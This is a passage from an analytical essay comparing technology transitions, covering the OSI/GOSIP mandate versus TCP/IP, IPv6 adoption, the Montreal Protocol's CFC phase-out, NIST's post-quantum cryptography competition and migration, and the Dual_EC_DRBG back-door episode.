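Bill Nowicki, who worked on TCP/IP at Sun, said in the same discussion that Sun's OSI product earned very little, while TCP/IP came free with the operating system. A NASA network manager, Milo Medin, had told him that a supplier only had to show it could provide OSI, and that the agency didn't have to buy it. The published rule was stricter and required agencies to buy OSI products that met their needs. If the people running federal networks read the rule as Medin did, that would help explain why so little changed. Nowicki and Grant were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and both had worked with TCP/IP, but the official documents confirm most of the loopholes they describe.

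In the ten-developer example at the start, a government that was a large enough customer could move the whole industry by changing what it bought. GOSIP was an attempt to do this. It failed partly because an agency that bought OSI software but didn't use it added nobody to the OSI network, so the purchase didn't make OSI more useful to anyone else.

### The end of the mandate

In January 1994, the technology columnist Bradner (1994) wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that TCP/IP use had kept growing despite the mandate. By then, a panel of nine federal agency officials, including Medin, was reviewing the mandate. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs, and that agencies should choose protocols based on costs, available products, their existing equipment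 and whom they needed to communicate with.

NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, which Medin presented to Internet engineers that March, report 81 comments on the panel's draft. American organisations favoured it two to one, while comments from abroad opposed it three to one. Most standards organisations also opposed it. Medin was pleased with the outcome and predicted that networks would converge "due to market forces, not Government fiat".

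On 15 May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP. The requirement had been in force for less than five years.

### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

Medin's description leaves out the US government's role in making TCP/IP so strong in the market. The government had paid for its development, made the software available in popular operating systems and forced the first few hundred computers to use it. As with the US Navy and light-water reactors, one part of a government gave a technology a head start before another part tried to promote an alternative.

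TCP/IP was also much cheaper. Companies could implement it for free, but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time. An IBM engineer in France told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate, but that a manager choosing between them would compare something expensive with something he could simply load. Price mattered in Europe too. Crocker (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, recalled that much of his company's TCP/IP revenue came from Europe, even though enthusiasm for OSI was centred there.

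In *OSI*, a response to Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) argues that TCP/IP's lead in users was at least as important as the committee's problems, because people join a network to reach others. Both explanations are probably right, since each year the committee spent on drafts gave TCP/IP another year to gain users. But the delay probably mattered more at first. Until 1992 the US government did not allow commercial traffic on the main part of the Internet, so a finished and affordable OSI could have reached most businesses before TCP/IP did. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

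### The case for OSI

It was reasonable to support OSI. In the 1980s the Internet was a research network, and a business that wanted to connect computers from different makers had few alternatives. In March 1991 the trade publisher Datapro (1991) still expected GOSIP to give federal users a newer and more capable set of standards, as TCP/IP had done in the decade before. OSI also trained a generation of network engineers, which Russell thinks historians overlook when they treat it only as a bureaucratic failure.

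Others argue that TCP/IP's supporters should have borrowed more from OSI. One engineer in the 2022 email discussion, who signed himself Karl, thinks that Internet engineers' hostility to OSI led them to ignore its ideas too often. Russell's main example is from July 1992. TCP/IP had limits on addressing and routing that its designers had not expected, and some of the Internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol, CLNP, as a solution. Hundreds of engineers protested, and the leaders who had proposed it lost their positions.

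Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, disputes this account. He sat on one of the Internet's steering bodies at the time and believed CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning a fair comparison. In his view, the engineers were angry because a board had chosen CLNP before they had finished evaluating the options. If he is right, the 1992 revolt is better evidence of how little authority anyone had over Internet engineers by then than of prejudice against OSI. David Clark, another Internet pioneer, summed up their attitude that year by rejecting "kings, presidents and voting".

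### IPv6 and the cost of waiting

The engineers eventually agreed on their own successor to IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use. IPv4 uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6, which they designed in the second half of the 1990s, uses 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nobody seriously disputes that this is enough, so IPv6 did not have to compete with another successor as OSI had competed with TCP/IP.

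But a computer that has only an IPv6 address can't send packets directly to one that has only an IPv4 address, so most operators run both versions or use equipment that translates between them. DARPA used the same solutions in 1982, but nobody has the power to switch off IPv4 as DARPA switched off the old protocol at the end of that year. An operator that runs short of IPv4 addresses can make many devices share one, or buy more from an organisation that has spare ones.

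Adoption of IPv6 has been slow. Russell put IPv6 at about 1 per cent of global Internet traffic in 2013. *Halfway there?* (Carpenter, 2026), by the same Brian Carpenter who asked in 1989 whether OSI was too late, noted that Google's measure of IPv6 use first reached 50 per cent on 28 March 2026. *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50% across Google services, matching IPv4* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described reaching 50 per cent as a brief moment.

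The 2013 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that Google's figure is the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. APNIC, which hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, considers 50% a significant milestone but warns that a single global figure hides large differences between places. In a reply to Carpenter, another engineer pointed out that Google's figure also leaves out traffic in China.

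Google's figure may overstate IPv6 use across the Internet as a whole. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that it mostly reflects people watching YouTube. At an exchange in Seattle where networks pass traffic to each other, IPv6 accounted for only about 10 per cent of traffic. Bush admitted that he had not looked at other exchanges, and one exchange is not a representative sample. The safest conclusion is that about half of Google's users can use IPv6, and that a smaller share of all traffic probably uses it.

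A connection can use IPv6 only if both ends support it, so having half of users on IPv6 also means less than it sounds. If half of all users and half of all websites had it, and the two were unrelated, only a quarter of visits could use it. At 90 per cent each, 81 per cent could. An operator that adopts IPv6 early therefore has to pay to run IPv4 as well for as long as a significant minority of others depend on it, and gets much of the saving only when it can turn IPv4 off.

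It is hard to say whether this delay has been a mistake. Sharing addresses and running two versions for decades both have drawbacks. But the Internet kept growing throughout, and operators could wait to switch until they had to replace old equipment anyway. A forced change in, say, 2005 would have cut off a huge number of people with working connections.

### Control, substitutes and deadlines

| | ARPANET, 1983 | OSI under GOSIP | IPv6 |
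|---|---|---|---|
| Control of access | DARPA could disconnect anyone who did not change | Agencies could keep using TCP/IP | No one can switch off IPv4 |
| Working substitute | Yes, already running on several computers in 1981 | Incomplete when the mandate began | Yes |
| Cost of moving early | Low, because computers could run both and relays helped the rest | High, with expensive products and few people to reach | Moderate, because operators pay for both versions |
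| Fixed date | NCP ended on 1 January 1983 | Purchasing rule began on 15 August 1990, with no end date for TCP/IP | No common date |
| Result | The network changed within about a year of the plan | The government dropped the rule in 1995 | About half of Google's users in 2026 |

A deadline by itself achieved very little. GOSIP's was 15 August 1990, but nothing stopped working that day. DARPA's deadline mattered because NCP users would lose their connections when it arrived.

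More control would not have saved OSI either. If the US government had banned TCP/IP from its networks in 1990, agencies would have had to rely on OSI protocols that still lacked standards for dynamic routing and directories. The waivers that weakened the mandate also made it easy to abandon, and the government was better off with a weak mandate because OSI was such a poor substitute. DARPA, by contrast, set its deadline for switching to TCP/IP only after the protocols were running on several machines.

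IPv6 had a working design and let early adopters keep communicating with everyone else, which has been enough for slow progress without a central authority. But as long as early adopters also run IPv4, a company that has never installed IPv6 can still reach them, so it is under less pressure to switch. DARPA's relays had the same drawback, so the plan had to end them on the day NCP went out of service.

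Russell called a later chapter on the period *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. The ARPANET is a good but small example of those advantages. DARPA had to move about 250 computers to TCP/IP, and it funded much of their owners' work. It could not have used the same method on the Internet of the 1990s, where most new users did not depend on its funding.

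## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty ends a shared technology

DARPA could make a few hundred computers change protocols because it controlled their network. Nobody had that kind of control over the world's chemical companies in the 1980s. Evidence was growing that one of their most useful products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), was damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates from United Nations data that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

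### Why companies kept making CFCs

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they are cheap to make. Companies first sold them in 1928 to replace refrigerator coolants that were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam, run air conditioners and clean microchips. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Its scale gave it a large advantage over its rivals.

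In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would lead to more skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans by 1978, which was easy because pump sprays and other propellants cost little. But most European governments refused to do the same, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. By 1986, growing use in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam had brought world production back to the level of the mid-1970s.

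Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, because manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much. Buyers could have afforded the increase. If the CFC accounts for 1 per cent of a refrigerator's price, a substitute at five times the cost adds only 4 per cent. But refrigerator makers had no reason to pay more for a chemical that cooled no better. If one chemical company had stopped making CFCs on its own, its competitors would have made them instead and taken its sales. This was a cooperation problem, since each company gained by keeping the old product whatever the others did.

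### How the treaty worked

Governments began with an agreement that required little of them and made it stricter as substitutes improved.

| Year | Agreement | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, and a framework for later limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 |
| 1990 | London amendment | A complete phase-out by 2000, more chemicals and a fund for developing countries |
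| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment | Tighter targets and more chemicals |
| 2007 | Montreal adjustment | A faster phase-out of HCFCs, a family of CFC substitutes |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Limits on HFCs, another family of substitutes |

The 1987 target was less strict than it looks, because developing countries did not yet have to limit their use. Time magazine put the expected cut in world production at 35 per cent. After later amendments, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

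The treaty limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that if the treaty had limited only production, a member could have closed its factories and imported CFCs from a non-member. Members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. They threatened to extend this ban to products made using CFCs that didn't contain them, but experts decided this was impracticable.

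Developing countries objected that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80 per cent of CFC consumption. The 1990 amendment therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also got a slower timetable, but had to reach the same end point. They wanted access to the new technology too. Governments promised to help, but refused to force companies to license it.

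Expert panels advised the members, and the OECD considers this formal use of scientific, economic and technical advice one of the treaty's main innovations. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had committees for particular uses. Its founding co-chair, Stephen Andersen, also helped lead the committee on solvents, coatings and adhesives, according to Andersen and Sherman. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed substitutes one use at a time, so a company needed approval for, say, a particular solvent in electronics cleaning. Dugoua found 1,001 requests for approval on the agency's website.

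The treaty also allowed exemptions for uses that members judged essential and that had no substitute yet. The best-known example is asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. Companies worked on replacing these CFCs too, and the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection combines an asthma drug with a substitute propellant.

Unlike MITI's computer project or the US government's OSI mandate, the treaty restricted the old technology without choosing a new one. This was useful because it left electronics companies free to switch to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of buying the other solvent DuPont had hoped to sell them.

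### The effect on research

To find out whether the treaty increased research on substitutes, Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts had identified as candidates. She searched about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for all their names. Mentions of the chemicals rose sharply after 1987, but research on industrial chemicals might have been growing even without the treaty.

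She therefore needed chemicals with similar uses that were unrelated to ozone, and chose from those that US law calls hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. She left out three that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes and any that appeared in far more documents than the average substitute. From the rest, she kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were most similar to those of the substitutes.

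Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes. Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 per cent. In the years to 1995, it appeared in about 13 more scientific articles a year, an increase of 576 per cent from a base of 2.2.

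This method counts a patent once for every substitute it mentions, and almost 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua also counted each document only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants that had matched it before the treaty. This second method gave increases of 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles. These lower estimates are safer, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

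Businesses filed about 96 per cent of the patents, and Dugoua knows of no government programme that paid for this research. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had not done so before. A rule can therefore redirect private research without a subsidy and attract companies from outside the existing industry.

It is less clear how much of the increase the 1987 treaty itself caused. The estimates include the effects of later amendments and national laws. In March 1988, scientists also confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone "hole" discovered over Antarctica three years earlier. This news affected the CFC substitutes but not the comparison chemicals. To check whether consumer pressure explained the increase, Dugoua looked at six substitutes with only industrial uses. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely cause.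 But the news about CFCs could have led companies to expect stricter national laws even without a treaty.

### Were substitutes nearly ready?

Perhaps companies were already moving away from CFCs, and the treaty only formalized the change. Sunstein (2011) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States was willing to join because of the costs and benefits it expected. In earlier work that Dugoua quotes, he wrote that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives".

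DuPont's history supports only part of this claim. The company started looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s and had identified several by the end of the decade, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that all proved too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s new scientific reports predicted much less ozone loss, and the Reagan administration opposed further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, and other manufacturers also ended their programmes around 1981. The manufacturers knew which chemicals might work, but had no reason to spend money on them while customers could still buy CFCs.

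After the discovery of the ozone hole, DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. The company said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough incentive to develop substitutes, and that with the right incentives they could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

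Even then the most important substitute, HFC-134a, was not ready. It was DuPont's main candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, but *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* in the Los Angeles Times reported that the company expected at least five more years of safety tests. DuPont introduced its first HFC refrigerants in 1991, according to *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* in the trade publication ACHR News.

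Dugoua's monthly figures show that patenting rose gradually after the treaty. If companies had been keeping finished inventions secret until it created a market for them, they would have rushed to patent them in late 1987, before competitors did. DuPont and its rival Allied probably did have a head start on a few technologies, since within weeks of the treaty they filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily. But patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade, which suggests that most of the work came later.

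DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a treaty. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for over a decade, whereas the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance between a company and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". DuPont's officials insisted that they had simply followed the science. Profits from substitutes depended on regulation, because customers would not pay the higher price while another company could sell them CFCs.

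The objection is fairly convincing for the first cuts. Companies could recycle CFCs or use less of them, and they already made one substitute, HCFC-22, on a large scale. The objection is much weaker for the complete phase-out, which governments failed to agree on in 1987 but accepted in 1990. Dugoua argues that the modest first target helped make the phase-out possible, because it led companies to do research that reduced the expected cost of going further.

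### Why countries joined and stayed

No world government can enforce a treaty, so its members must be willing to keep to it. Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions, which made membership self-enforcing because, once enough countries had joined, the others were better off joining too.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to join the treaty, and it trades 0.05 units' worth of the affected products with each of 100 other countries. Complying would cost it 3 units more than it gains from the ozone it saves, so it stays out if there is no trade rule. Now suppose a rule restricts members to trading these products with members, which leaves outsiders to trade only with each other. If 50 others have joined, staying out costs the country 2.5 units in lost trade, while joining costs 5.5 (3 for complying and 2.5 in lost trade). If 90 have joined, staying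 out costs 4.5 and joining costs 3.5. The country is better off joining once more than 80 others have joined. If a fund pays 2 of the 3 units, that threshold falls to 60.

The trade rule therefore turned a cooperation problem into a coordination problem. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about such treaties in general, but describes it as the best case. A trade threat from a handful of small countries would achieve little. But the United States and the main European countries had joined the Montreal Protocol by the end of 1988, so outsiders stood to lose access to large markets.

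Outsiders also had to believe the threat of trade restrictions. Barrett thinks they did, because members would benefit from restrictions that stopped CFC production from moving to non-members. He says members never had to impose them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 197 states are in the treaty and that none has used its right to leave.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target.

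The trade restrictions probably mattered, but nobody can say how many countries would have joined without them, because poorer members also received money and substitutes were becoming available. Barrett acknowledges that conditions were "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes.

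### The cost of choosing the nearest substitute

Companies looked for chemicals as similar to CFCs as possible so that they could keep most of their equipment. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine and does not deplete ozone. But *Instantaneous Clear Sky Radiative Forcings of Halogenated Gases* (2023) notes that HCFCs and HFCs, like CFCs, are greenhouse gases.

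Maxwell and Briscoe had already written in 1997 that HFC-134a was a more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, unit for unit. Carmakers were adopting it rapidly anyway, although some of their executives worried that it might not stay acceptable in the long term. The treaty restricted chemicals according to the harm they did to ozone, so it gave companies no reason to avoid HFCs. A rule that counted warming as well as ozone damage might have produced better substitutes, but it would have been harder to agree on in 1987.

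The switch still helped the climate overall, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse-gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

In 2016, 29 years after the original agreement, governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to restrict them progressively. *Automated fragment identification for electron ionisation mass spectrometry* (2021), which describes a way to detect such chemicals in the air, reports that hydrofluoroolefins, another family of fluorine compounds, are already replacing HFCs in refrigeration and foam.

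## Post-quantum cryptography: a standards body replaces a method by open competition

A large quantum computer could break the methods that browsers, banks and software makers use to set up secure connections. Nobody has built one yet, so cryptographers are preparing for a future threat, whereas the Montreal Protocol dealt with damage that scientists could already measure. Their replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In 2016 NIST, the US agency that had scored DARPA's speech tests and issued the OSI mandate, invited anyone to propose such methods or try to break them.

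### Why so much depends on a few methods

Ordinary encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and the recipient needs the same key to read it. But a browser and a website it has never visited must first agree on a key over a connection that others may be listening to. In public-key cryptography, the website publishes a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key, which is the only key that can unlock it. The browser can then use the public key to lock a new secret key and send it to the website, a step called key establishment. The owner of a private key can also use it to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Signatures show that a website is genuine or that a software update comes from its maker.

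These methods rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. If the number has hundreds of digits, no existing computer can find its factors in a useful time. RSA depends on this difficulty, and elliptic-curve methods depend on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems, so the main public-key methods would fail together. Dung and Mai worry about this kind of shared weakness in AI safety methods.

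According to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, most industry experts expect a machine that can break this cryptography, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but their estimates of the date vary widely.

Waiting to switch until a quantum computer can break current encryption would be too late for some data, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and finishes switching to post-quantum encryption in 2035. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until 2055, so a quantum computer built before then could expose it.

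Even so, a company gains little by moving first. Its customers can't see the difference, and the people whose records leak in 2045 will bear most of the loss. A new method also works only if both the website and the browser support it.

### Eighty-two proposals and a long series of attacks

In *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (2016), NIST asked for proposals by 30 November 2017. It published the rules and judging criteria in advance. NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 that met its requirements.

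| Date | Methods still under consideration or chosen |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | 69 |
| January 2019 | 26 |
| July 2020 | 15 |
| July 2022 | 4 chosen for standards, 4 others kept for more study |
| August 2024 | First 3 standards published |
| March 2025 | 1 more chosen as a backup |

Of the 26 methods in the second round, 17 were for encryption or key establishment and nine for signatures, according to The Daily Swig's *Quest to find new quantum-resistant standards*. NIST asked cryptographers to spend the next year studying how well the methods would perform in practice. Route Fifty's *NIST again narrows post-quantum encryption algorithm candidates* (2020) reported that NIST had cut the list to 15.

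Anyone could try to break a candidate, and the rival teams had an obvious reason to. Some attacks came very late. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to break Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE, a key-establishment method with unusually small keys, failed even later. NIST kept it for further study in July 2022. Within weeks, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* They used an ordinary computer and attacked the smallest version, but their method also worked on the larger ones. It drew on a mathematical result from 1997, so in principle someone could have found the attack before SIKE entered the competition.

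SIKE had by then survived more than four and a half years of public scrutiny. The winning methods had survived about as long, so their survival is only limited evidence that they are secure. Cryptographers had studied some of the underlying problems for much longer, which is better evidence than the competition alone can provide, but it isn't proof.

### Limiting the cost of a bad choice

NIST chose several methods. The August 2024 standards consist of one for key establishment, ML-KEM, and two for signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, so a good attack on lattices might defeat both. SLH-DSA depends on different mathematics and could replace ML-DSA, but ML-KEM had no such substitute. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM, according to ExecutiveGov's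 *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. NIST also ran another competition for signatures and moved nine candidates to a third round in May 2026.

Users can also limit the risk with a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The Belgian attack would have exposed a company's messages at once if it had used SIKE alone, but a company that had combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve method would have been no worse off than before it adopted SIKE. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST accepts hybrids but regards them as temporary, because they add cost and complexity and may introduce new security risks.

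NIST could drop SIKE without affecting the rest of the competition, whereas MITI had built its whole project around logic programming. Outsiders could propose and criticise designs, but NIST made the decision, so it avoided the OSI committee's habit of including rival designs to satisfy everyone.

The competition took almost eight years from the call to the first standards, and during that time attackers could keep collecting messages protected only by the old methods. A faster competition might have protected more data, but if it had ended in 2021, NIST would have chosen before anyone knew how to break Rainbow or SIKE.

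Cryptography also suits this kind of contest unusually well, because an attacker who recovers a secret key has shown beyond dispute that a method failed. Getting an AI model to misbehave once shows only that its safety training isn't perfect, which developers already knew, and people may still disagree about whether another method would have done better.

### How most browser traffic changed

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, turned on post-quantum key establishment by default in October 2022. NIST had announced its choice of method three months earlier and would not publish the final standard for almost two more years. A connection could use the new method only if the browser also supported it, and Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) attributes the rapid growth in its use since then to browsers that turned it on by default.

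InfoQ (2025) reports that 29 per cent of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network had this protection at the start of 2025. By the last week of October, the share was more than half, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). After the US government set new deadlines in June 2026, Cloudflare put the share at over two-thirds of browser traffic.

The latest figure also counts requests from automated programs, such as those that index pages for search engines. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, found post-quantum encryption in 57.3 per cent of all requests from July to September 2026, up from 32.0 per cent a year earlier. The share using IPv6 fell from 31 to 30 per cent. Automated programs made about 35 per cent of the requests. If two-thirds of the other requests had post-quantum encryption, only about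 40 per cent of the automated ones did. One would expect this gap if most of the growth came from browser updates, because the owners of automated programs have to update them separately.

Website owners and their visitors mostly didn't have to do anything. Cloudflare turned on the new method for all its customers' sites at once, and a few browser makers could reach most of the world's users with an update. Browsers that support the new method can still use the old one with websites that don't, so browser makers could move early without cutting anyone off. In terms of the ten-developer example, the first few companies to move gave up little by doing so, and they controlled most of the network.

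These figures come only from Cloudflare's network, where every site supports post-quantum encryption, so the share across the whole web is probably lower. A visit to a Cloudflare customer can also involve a second connection, from Cloudflare to the customer's own server. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks support on those servers separately, so a request that counts as protected may use only the older encryption on the second connection.

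### Deadlines for governments and their suppliers

Mandates can't explain much of this growth, since the main US deadlines are still years away. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its goal for moving federal systems to the new methods. NIST published a draft plan for retiring the old public-key methods in November 2024 and the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026.

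NIST will "deprecate" the old methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. The data's owner may keep using a deprecated method after assessing the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the purpose in question (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The final plan is stricter than the draft, which deprecated only the shorter keys. It covers RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

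An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) sets earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. It requires agencies to use post-quantum key establishment in these systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a proposed rule that would make certain contractors comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. A supplier that has to build the new methods into a product for the government has little reason to leave them out of the version it sells to everyone else.

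Other governments are moving at a similar pace. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports milestones between 2028 and 2030 in Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to finish their own migrations in 2029, before the US government's deadline for its most sensitive systems.

The federal schedule looks ambitious. MeriTalk cites NIST's finding that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from a standard to full use. Counting from August 2024, the change would finish between 2034 and 2044. Yet Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, because attackers can already collect data. Both concerns are reasonable, since a deadline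 can come too late to protect secrets and still leave too little time to replace the equipment.

GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully prepared for post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, only one had a complete inventory of its priority systems that used vulnerable cryptography, and none had tested the new methods in its own environment. Eighteen reported a lack of expertise. The government has estimated that moving its priority systems will cost about $7.1 billion, much of it to replace old systems that can't support the new methods.

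GAO completed the audit in September 2025, before the new order, so agencies may have improved since. But by October, most human traffic on Cloudflare's network already used post-quantum encryption. An agency has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in products it bought years ago, whereas a browser maker controls its own code and can update it remotely.

The mandate is stronger than the one for OSI because it requires agencies to use the new methods in their priority systems, not just buy them. Working products also exist. NIST has asked patent holders to come forward, and Moody and colleagues report that nobody has identified a patent that users would need to license to comply with the transition plan.

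### Certificates and devices that can't change

Post-quantum encryption prevents someone who records a message now from decrypting it later with a quantum computer, but an attacker with such a computer could still forge a signature and pose as a bank. To prevent this, websites need new certificates, the signed files that prove their identity to a browser. Cloudflare wrote in 2026 that this part of the transition had "only just begun".

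One obstacle is the size of the new signatures. According to slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026), a signature takes up 384 bytes with a common version of RSA and 2,420 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. If a website needs five signatures and two public keys to prove its identity, it has to send about 2,700 bytes with RSA and 14,700 with ML-DSA. This would slow down every new connection a little. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes an alternative called Merkle Tree Certificates, which Cloudflare and Google's Chrome browser are testing. The issuer signs a large batch of certificates once, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch.

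Websites also have to turn off the old signatures to get the full benefit. As long as a browser still accepts them, an attacker can forge one and pretend the website supports nothing newer. But a website that turns them off loses visitors with old browsers. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* notes that servers will have to keep supporting these visitors during the transition. Signatures therefore resemble IPv6 much more than key establishment does, because early movers must keep the old system running for everyone else.

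Replacing signatures is less urgent, because a signature forged in 2036 can't be used to impersonate a website in 2026. The exception is long-lived equipment whose code for checking software updates can't be changed after manufacture. If a factory installs a controller of this kind in 2027 and uses it until 2045, the controller has to be able to verify post-quantum signatures from the day it is made. Otherwise, an attacker with a quantum computer could sign a malicious update that the controller would accept, and the owner could only fix this by replacing the hardware.

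### Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a suspected back door

Before the competition, NIST had approved a method that probably contained a deliberate weakness. In 2006 it published a standard with four ways of generating the random numbers that computers need to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

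Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed constants, and the standard didn't show how the NSA had chosen them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that matched them. Anyone with that number and a short sample of the generator's output could predict all its later output. Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse anyone of doing this, and NIST kept the method in its standard.

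In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The NSA has never published the secret number or admitted to having it, so the evidence is strong but circumstantial.

Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit for software developers. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. Developers who kept the toolkit's default settings got the suspect generator without choosing it, just as most web users later got post-quantum encryption.

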